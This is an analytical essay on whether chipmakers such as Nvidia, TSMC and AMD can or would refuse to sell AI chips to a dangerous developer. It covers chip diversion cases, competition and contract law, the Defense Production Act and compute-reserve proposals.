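Nvidia has begun to change how it checks its customers. When the board reinstated Huang, the company announced a National Security and Export Control Committee made up only of independent directors. It also began looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a different board committee. These changes should make it harder for a salesperson or a chief executive to push through a sale that the compliance staff oppose.

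In its December filing, Nvidia admitted that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and that managers had failed to report relationships they should have disclosed (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*). The board's investigation now also covers Nvidia's former head of worldwide sales operations, that executive's relationship with a former sales leader at Supermicro, and possible breaches of export rules. The investigation has not finished, and Nvidia says the weaknesses caused no misstatement in its past accounts.

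Staff who don't report conflicts of interest are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use Nvidia as a gatekeeper. Refusing to supply a developer works only if many people in sales, at server makers and in management all decline to make a profitable exception. If even one senior person has a private reason to approve the order, the developer may get the chips despite being correctly listed as blocked.

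TechPowerUp reports that Nvidia is also making location checks on its GPUs mandatory for AI cloud providers outside the United States. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install, so the new requirement probably makes a voluntary check compulsory.

Location checks could give a chipmaker information about its chips after delivery, which it has mostly lacked. The checks don't stop a chip from working, but Nvidia could refuse the next order from a cloud company whose GPUs turned up in the wrong country. That threat matters to a cloud company that buys new GPUs every few months, but much less to a buyer that plans to buy only one cluster.

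The checks would also do little against a developer that keeps its chips where it told Nvidia they would be. A location check can show that a GPU is in Texas, but not whether it is being used for a chatbot or for a model trained to attack computer networks. The new requirement doesn't apply to American cloud providers.

### TSMC and Sophgo

In October 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. The research firm TechInsights had taken apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators and found a die made by TSMC, which was not supposed to be making such chips for Huawei. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

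TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo while the American government was still working out its response. The following month, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers in general, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on its trade blacklist. So a manufacturer can quickly refuse a single company without waiting for a new rule. But TSMC had evidence that its chips were reaching a blacklisted company, and it could have faced large fines if it had kept shipping.

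The refusal of Sophgo's orders also came late, and it did not recover the dies that Huawei already had. The Center for Strategic and International Studies puts the number of Ascend dies made by TSMC at more than 2 million. That would be enough for about a million of Huawei's 910C accelerators, at two dies each and before any production losses, or well over a year and a half of output at the rate Huawei reportedly planned for 2026.

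The US government then tried to make manufacturers identify the final user earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for chip manufacturers and packaging companies. A manufacturer must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data centre chip unless the government trusts the designer or acceptable evidence shows otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

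Such checks could affect a developer that commissioned its own accelerator after Nvidia turned it down. TSMC would have to know who designed the chip, and a large unfamiliar design would attract attention. But the rule sorts designers by country and approval status, so it would give TSMC no reason to refuse an American developer working with an approved designer such as Broadcom.

### How much gets through

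Megaspeed received more than $800 million worth of chips despite being on Nvidia's block list. This case casts the most doubt on the idea that a chipmaker can single out one buyer, because Nvidia had already identified the company. Megaspeed has since come under scrutiny over whether chips it obtained went to China illegally, but investigators have not published a conclusion.

At about $5 million a rack, $800 million would buy 160 Blackwell racks, or 11,520 GPUs, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days. Some of the chips were probably older and less powerful, but even one failure of this size could provide enough computing for a large training run.

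Nobody knows precisely how many chips are diverted to users whom the seller or a government meant to exclude. Deutscher reported that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has acknowledged that some of the company's chips were diverted to China, but the scale was still unknown after his testimony to Congress, according to EconoTimes. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips entered China in three months of 2025.

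These figures are too old to describe the situation in late 2026, and the range is very wide. At the low estimate, the chips would be a nuisance to the US government but too few for any single developer to build the 50,000-GPU example cluster. If the middle estimate is right and every chip was as powerful as an H100, the chips together had slightly more computing power than that cluster.

Chips diverted to excluded buyers could make up only 1% of Nvidia's data centre sales and still be enough for a large training run every quarter. In the October quarter, 1% of those sales was about $1.1 billion, enough to buy 215 Blackwell racks, or 15,500 GPUs. A developer needs about 13,000 of these GPUs to perform 10²⁶ operations in three months.

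That calculation assumes that all the diverted chips go to one developer, but many buyers would compete for them. A mixture of chips is also much harder to turn into a cluster than a delivery of identical racks. Diversion weakens a refusal but doesn't make it pointless, because the refused developer would still have to pay more and wait longer, with no assurance that the next batch would arrive.

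The new rule is already affecting large companies that want to grow quickly. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. Their warnings suggest that diverted chips can't easily replace their legal supply, but both companies serve huge numbers of users and need far more chips than a developer that wants to train one dangerous model.

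The rule has also led cloud companies that rent out chips to cut off some of their own users, because they could otherwise lose their chip supply. EconoTimes reports that Bitdeer AI Cloud has blocked internet traffic from China and other countries under American arms embargoes and tightened its checks on all customers.

### Stopping a country and stopping a company

The sellers stopped these shipments because of export rules or evidence that their chips were reaching China. None of the cases involved a chipmaker refusing an American developer because it thought the developer's work was dangerous. Three differences make it hard to predict from these cases what Nvidia would do about a domestic developer.

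Location and ownership are relatively easy to check. To stop shipments to Malaysia, Nvidia and Dell can search their orders for Malaysian addresses. Finding companies with Chinese parents takes more work, but corporate records often help. Judging whether a developer has become dangerous requires knowing what its staff are doing, and a chipmaker normally has no access to that information.

For a large order, however, identifying the buyer could be easier than these cases suggest, because a developer that orders 695 racks in its own name for a 140-megawatt site isn't hiding. The Megaspeed and Sophgo cases become more relevant after a refusal, when the developer has a reason to look for chips elsewhere, or if the order is small enough for a server maker to fill without consulting Nvidia.

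The export rule covers AMD's advanced accelerators as well as Nvidia's, so when Nvidia stops a delivery to Singapore, AMD can't simply take the order. AMD could, however, supply an American developer that Nvidia refused on its own initiative.

The rule also favours the kind of developer that a safety refusal would have to stop. An American company can still receive racks in Singapore that a Singaporean company can't get without a licence. Server makers also need other buyers for any machines they can no longer send to Malaysia or Thailand, so an American developer with cash and a finished building might get its first cluster sooner.

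## Whether a chipmaker may refuse a developer, and whether it would

An American chipmaker can usually turn down a new order from an American developer without giving a reason, but it has much less freedom to back out once it has accepted the order. Nvidia stopped deliveries to Southeast Asia in November 2026 in response to an export rule. No such rule covers a developer building in Texas, so to refuse one, Nvidia would have to rely on its ordinary rights as a seller and be willing to use them.

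### Choosing customers under competition law

The American rule on refusing customers comes from *United States v. Colgate* (1919). Colgate, the soap maker, refused to sell to shops that undercut its suggested prices. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may use "independent discretion as to parties with whom he will deal", as long as it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. A small chipmaker could therefore refuse a developer because it distrusts the developer's safety record or prefers another customer.

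A monopolist has less freedom to refuse. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and wouldn't sell it lift tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, largely because it had given up profitable sales for no apparent reason except to hurt a rival. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court declined to extend that ruling to a telephone company accused of giving competitors poor access to its network. It described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

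A developer that Nvidia refused would struggle to win under *Aspen*. The developer would be a customer rather than a competitor, so refusing it does little to protect a monopoly. A first-time buyer also has no earlier dealings with Nvidia to cite. A developer that Google cut off would have a somewhat better argument, since Google competes with the developers it supplies, but would still have to show that Google had monopoly power.

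Whether Nvidia could legally refuse a developer may depend mostly on its reason. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), an Ohio newspaper turned away advertisers that also bought time on a new local radio station, and the Supreme Court found this unlawful. If Nvidia refused developers because they also bought from AMD, as some rivals and customers have feared, it would face similar legal trouble. A developer refused on safety grounds could try to show that Nvidia was really punishing it for buying from AMD.

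Chipmakers face much more legal risk if they agree to refuse the same developer than if each decides alone, because competition law treats agreements among competitors much more harshly. Good intentions may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court did not accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

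If only Nvidia refuses to supply a developer, the developer can probably get AMD accelerators in six to 12 months. A joint refusal by Nvidia, AMD and Google would be far more effective at cutting the developer off, but it is also the most likely to be illegal. Each company could lawfully decide on its own to refuse. The companies could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a joint plan, or lobby together for a law requiring them to refuse.

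European Union law is stricter with dominant suppliers, but it mostly protects established customers. In *United Brands* (1978), the European Court of Justice held that a dominant banana supplier could not cut off a long-standing customer that placed ordinary orders. In *BP v Commission*, decided the same year, the court let BP cut deliveries to an occasional customer more than to regular ones during the 1973 oil crisis. A new cluster owner would resemble BP's occasional customer. To demand access as a newcomer, it would probably have to meet the test in *Bronner* (1998), which requires the product to be indispensable. That is hard to prove because AMD also sells accelerators.

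A chipmaker that is dominant in Europe would also have trouble defending a refusal on safety grounds. Hilti, which makes nail guns, argued that safety justified its attempts to keep customers from using other companies' nails. In 1991 a European court rejected this argument, reasoning that a dominant company should take such concerns to the authorities instead of acting on them itself. Nvidia could expect a similar ruling if it refused to supply a European customer because it had decided on its own that the customer's AI research was too dangerous.

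### Declining an order and breaking one

Suppose Nvidia refuses a developer's request for 695 racks. The developer loses time but usually has no legal claim. If Nvidia had signed a contract to deliver the racks for $3.5 billion and then withheld them, the developer could buy elsewhere and sue for the difference. If comparable AMD machines cost $4.2 billion, the claim would start at $700 million. But large supply contracts often cap damages and exclude lost profits, so the developer might recover little for the months it spent waiting.

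A court can also order the seller to deliver if the buyer can't find a reasonable substitute. In *Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil* (1975), a federal court in Florida ordered Gulf to keep supplying jet fuel at the contract price during an oil shortage. A developer with a firm contract for scarce GPUs could ask for the same remedy. A trial could last longer than the delivery period, so the developer's best hope would be a preliminary order.

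A firm contract gives a developer some protection for chips it hasn't yet received. How early that protection begins depends on when Nvidia accepts the order. If a data centre contract used the same acceptance terms as Nvidia's online shop, Nvidia could back out almost until the racks left the factory. A chipmaker that wants to keep a right to refuse on safety grounds should write it into the contract, because general contract law won't provide one later.

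If the developer buys from a server maker such as Dell, Dell could still owe it the racks after Nvidia stops supplying the GPUs. A North Carolina court held a car dealer to its contract to supply school bus chassis after General Motors stopped taking orders, because the contract didn't require the dealer to get them from General Motors. Dell would have a better excuse than the car dealer had, because a contract for Nvidia racks names its source. In a 1985 case, an appeals court excused a seller of Nike goods after Nike learned who the seller was supplying and ended its dealership.

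A developer could still sue Nvidia itself if Nvidia pressed Dell to withhold finished racks, because American courts can hold a company liable for improperly causing someone else to break a contract. The outcome would probably depend on whether the judge thought Nvidia had a legitimate reason.

### Fair allocation in a shortage

Most American states have adopted section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on the sale of goods. It excuses a seller whose delivery has become impracticable because of an event that both sides had assumed wouldn't happen. The New York State Senate's *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions* requires a seller that loses only part of its capacity to make a "fair and reasonable" division of what remains. The seller must also tell each buyer about the delay and estimate that buyer's share.

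Suppose an earthquake damages a packaging plant, and a server maker that owes its customers 1,000 racks can build only 600. If it divides them in proportion to customers' orders, a developer with 100 racks on order gets 60. The law also lets the server maker include regular customers who have no contract. If they want another 200 racks, everyone gets half of what they asked for, and the developer gets 50.

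A new cluster owner has no claim to a share of the chips without a contract, and may get only a small share even with one. During the 1973 gasoline shortage, Atlantic Richfield rationed gasoline to its dealers according to how much each had bought in the same month a year earlier, and courts accepted this as fair. A chipmaker that did the same would need another method for customers with no purchase history, such as estimating their needs, and it would have a lot of discretion in that estimate.

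Nvidia's shortage in late 2026 probably doesn't qualify as an unexpected event. Under the official comments on the section, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version, a rise in market prices is an ordinary business risk. A severe shortage caused by a war or an embargo can excuse a seller, but not if the risk was clear enough when the parties signed. Nvidia said publicly in August 2026 that supply would remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028, so it could hardly claim in 2027 that the shortage was unexpected.

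Courts are also unsympathetic to sellers who promise too much. In *Roth Steel v. Sharon Steel*, a steel company kept accepting orders when it knew that raw materials were short, and an appeals court refused to excuse its breach. The court also objected that the company had diverted steel to its own new subsidiary. If Nvidia signed contracts for 120 racks and could build only 100, the buyers would be entitled to all 120 unless their contracts provided otherwise. A seller has a duty to allocate fairly only when it is legally excused from delivering in full, and ordinary excess demand does not excuse it.

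Section 2-615 wouldn't excuse a refusal based on a safety concern either, because the chipmaker could still deliver the racks. It does excuse a seller that complies in good faith with a government order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. But under the section's comments, a seller loses this excuse if it helped bring about the order. So if Nvidia signed a contract with a developer and then lobbied the government to block the delivery, it might stay within competition law and still have to pay for breaking the contract.

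### What the government can direct

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government put its own orders ahead of everyone else's. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) mentions it as a way for the government to buy AI chips "first in line". A company that receives such an order generally has to accept it and fill it before its commercial orders.

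A government claim on a server maker's output would delay a developer without singling it out. If a server maker had 3,000 racks on order and shipped 100 a week, a new customer's first rack would leave after 30 weeks. If the government claimed 20 of those racks each week, that wait would grow to 37.5 weeks, and other commercial customers would wait longer too.

The Act also gives the president some power to control how companies distribute scarce materials needed for national defence. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country. Using the same power against one developer would be hard to justify, because the government would have to explain how denying that developer chips helped it meet its own defence needs.

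Another part of the Act may be more useful, because it lets competing companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against competition claims. If officials could justify a joint refusal as a matter of national defence, Nvidia, AMD and Google might be able to coordinate without the legal risk they would otherwise face. No chipmaker has tried this, and Congress has to keep renewing most of the Act's powers.

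Congress has also considered telling chipmakers whom to serve first. The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in 2025, would have given American customers priority over some foreign ones. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* describes an early version that put American orders ahead of those from all other countries, including allies. That version's stated purpose was to help small businesses, start-ups and universities get the latest chips.

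The Senate passed the proposal in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). By then it mainly targeted sales to China and other countries of concern. The law firm Mintz (2025) explains that, before exporting advanced chips, chipmakers would have had to certify that American buyers had received a "right of first refusal".

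Nvidia called the bill unnecessary. Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?* quotes the company as saying that its foreign sales "do not deprive US customers of anything". That claim is hard to reconcile with the shortage of 2026, when selling a rack to one customer left another without one. It is more plausible for older chips made only for export, and CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* criticised the bill for covering those too.

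Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* warned that a backlog can arise for reasons a chipmaker doesn't control, and that regulators would then second-guess its forecasts. This concern seems fair, since people easily confuse a backlog with a shortage. The Trump administration argued that the bill would push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers, and its AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Republican senators to drop it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

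Congress left the measure out of the final defence bill that December. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* describes the omission as a major win for Nvidia. The measure would have done little for a new American cluster owner, because it would have put the owner ahead of customers in China, who made up very little of Nvidia's sales by late 2026, but not ahead of Microsoft or CoreWeave.

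The GAIN AI Act would also have made it harder for a chipmaker to refuse a developer on safety grounds. If a chipmaker had to satisfy American customers before it could export, turning away an American developer might have put its export sales at risk. A law that guarantees American buyers a place in the queue would need an exception for dangerous buyers, and someone would have to decide which buyers were dangerous.

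*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to another defence bill, which Congress was preparing in December 2026. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, also from Banks, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Act would neither require Nvidia to supply a developer in the United States nor prevent it from doing so.

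The frontier AI bills before Congress are also a poor fit. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. These powers apply to models and their developers rather than to chip sales, so a developer could comply with a ban on releasing its model and still receive racks.

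### Why a chipmaker would refuse, or wouldn't

Lost revenue is a weak deterrent during a shortage, because Nvidia can refuse a $3.5 billion order and sell the same racks to the next customer. Once supply catches up, it may have no other buyer. At a gross margin of 72%, refusing the example order would then lose Nvidia $2.5 billion of gross profit at Blackwell prices, or $4.3 billion at Vera Rubin prices. If the unsold servers that appeared in November are the start of a glut, Nvidia will soon find it harder to refuse customers.

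Refusing a developer could cost Nvidia more in lost sales to other customers than the order itself is worth. A cloud company that sees Nvidia cut off a developer over its research may decide to rely less on Nvidia. If customers moved 1% of their data centre purchases to rivals, Nvidia would lose about $1.1 billion in revenue each quarter, which over a year is more than the example order at Blackwell prices. Nvidia could also have trouble winning back the refused developer once the developer's software ran on AMD's or Google's chips.

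Nvidia's financial ties make some developers harder to refuse, above all OpenAI, because of the guarantee for the Ohio campus. Nvidia could much more easily turn away a newcomer it has not funded. It therefore has the least reason to refuse the largest developers, which are also the most likely to build the most capable models.

Nvidia's leadership doesn't share the concern that would lead a chipmaker to refuse a developer on safety grounds. After Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference audience to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Hsiao (2026) reports in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* that Huang had also suggested that warnings about AI-driven cyberattacks doubled as a sales pitch.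 A chief executive with these views is unlikely to turn down billions of dollars because a customer's model might be good at hacking.

Shareholders would probably object too. On the first trading day after the call for a slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell more than 2% before the American market opened, while SK Hynix closed down more than 6% and Samsung 4%, as 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026) reported. One day's share prices are weak evidence, but the falls aren't surprising, because companies that sell chips and memory earn less if their customers slow down.

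Legal liability currently gives a chipmaker some reason to refuse a developer, but not much. American courts rarely hold the seller of an ordinary product responsible for a customer's crime. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack just because the Islamic State used its generally available service. Nvidia would face more legal risk if it knew that a particular buyer planned an attack and shipped the racks anyway. This gives chipmakers a perverse incentive not to investigate their customers, because what they learn may expose them to liability.

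A scandal would hurt a chipmaker sooner than a lawsuit would. If a developer used a new cluster to train a model that shut down hospitals, journalists would ask who sold it the chips. Nvidia has already seen how damaging such questions can be. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reports that the company announced the expanded programmes on November 30, 2026, a day before Huang faced questions in Congress about chips that reached China. *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) describes further pressure from lawmakers.

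Government pressure is the most likely cause of a refusal. Nvidia depends on the Commerce Department for export licences worth far more than one developer's order, so even an informal request would influence its decision. Officials could abuse that influence. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a regulator may not coerce companies into cutting off a group because of its political views, and a developer that had criticised the government could make a similar complaint.

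AMD wants customers that Nvidia has annoyed, so it would probably refuse a developer only if the government required it or the danger was obvious. Google takes AI risk more seriously than Huang appears to, but it also competes with the developers that want its TPUs. If Google refused a developer on safety grounds, outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was being cautious or protecting its own business.

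### Should chip allocation be a tool of AI policy?

Sastry and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms. A large cluster is hard to hide, a seller can withhold a physical product, officials can count how much computing power someone has, and only a few companies can make the chips. Policymakers could therefore direct computing power towards beneficial projects and away from harmful ones without relying on a chipmaker's goodwill.

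The paper's most developed version of this idea for slowing AI is a "compute reserve". A government or group of governments would buy most of the leading chips at market prices, then resell or rent them out at a pace it considered safe. It could also stop unvetted buyers from getting large numbers of chips. The chipmaker would still be paid, which would remove its main reason to resist.

In an example from Sastry and colleagues, the reserve gives customers half of what they ordered over the past six months and holds the other half for at least six more months. To do this for Nvidia alone, at the company's sales rate in the October 2026 quarter, the reserve would have to buy about $108 billion of equipment. According to Epoch AI, the computing power a dollar buys grows by 49% a year, so that equipment would lose about 18% of its value, or $19 billion, in six months. The reserve could recover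 some of this by renting the machines out for less risky work.

Even this might not stop a determined developer, because half of the 50,000-GPU order would still be enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in under two months. According to the paper, a reserve would slow AI progress without reversing it, since developers would keep the chips they already had. To prevent a particular training run, a government would need to refuse the whole order or control how the developer used its machines.

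*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats chips as a convenient point of control. It warns about the effect of better algorithms, and adds that regulators would have to find untracked computing power, including chips in military facilities.

Mistakes are a more immediate problem. Sastry and colleagues call allocation a "blunt tool" because it works only if someone can tell in advance which users will do harm. Suppose 100 developers want clusters, two of them are dangerous, and a chipmaker's checks catch 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. The chipmaker would refuse an average of 1.8 dangerous developers and 4.9 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of its refusals would be mistakes. These numbers are invented, but any screening for something rare has this problem.

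A refusal works better as a penalty for past conduct. If a developer hid a serious accident or broke a legal limit on training, a regulator could block its next delivery without having to predict anything. Sastry and colleagues suggest using chip access to enforce rules in this way, though the threat wouldn't deter a developer that had finished buying chips.

Who decides to refuse a developer matters at least as much as whether the decision is correct. A chipmaker can refuse in secret, on bad evidence and without offering an appeal. It may also own shares in the developer's competitors, as Nvidia does. Sastry and colleagues recommend legal limits on what regulators can control, protection for whistleblowers and the chance to challenge decisions in court. They also recommend limiting controls to cases where the possible harm is too great to repair afterwards.

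Government control has its own dangers. The paper warns that officials could use power over computing to suppress dissent, and that companies could try to turn that power against their rivals. Still, a developer can sue a government agency for an arbitrary decision, but usually can't sue Nvidia for declining an order. If society wants a cutoff at the point of sale, it would be better for a public body to make the decision and for chipmakers to carry it out. This would also deal with most of the legal problems, since chipmakers could refuse together and would have a good defence if they had to break a contract.

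### What the slowdown calls asked of chipmakers

The best-known calls to slow AI in 2026 asked almost nothing of the companies that sell the chips. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter in July asking the US government for ways to slow development if necessary.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a more detailed proposal with three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider international agreement. Nvidia, AMD and TSMC have no role in any of these steps. Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported the call, though both run companies that were buying or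 leasing very large numbers of chips.

Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination among AI companies would be legally difficult without government support. Chipmakers would have the same problem if they agreed on which developers to refuse.

A practical reason to leave chipmakers out is that evaluators inside an AI company can see what it is training, whereas Nvidia sees mainly an order and a delivery address. But the plan relies on developers letting the evaluators in. A new cluster owner that refused could still buy GPUs, and the three steps would not require Nvidia to ask about the owner's safety practices first.

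*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The essay also urges the United States to maintain its chip export controls, which don't apply to a developer building in California.
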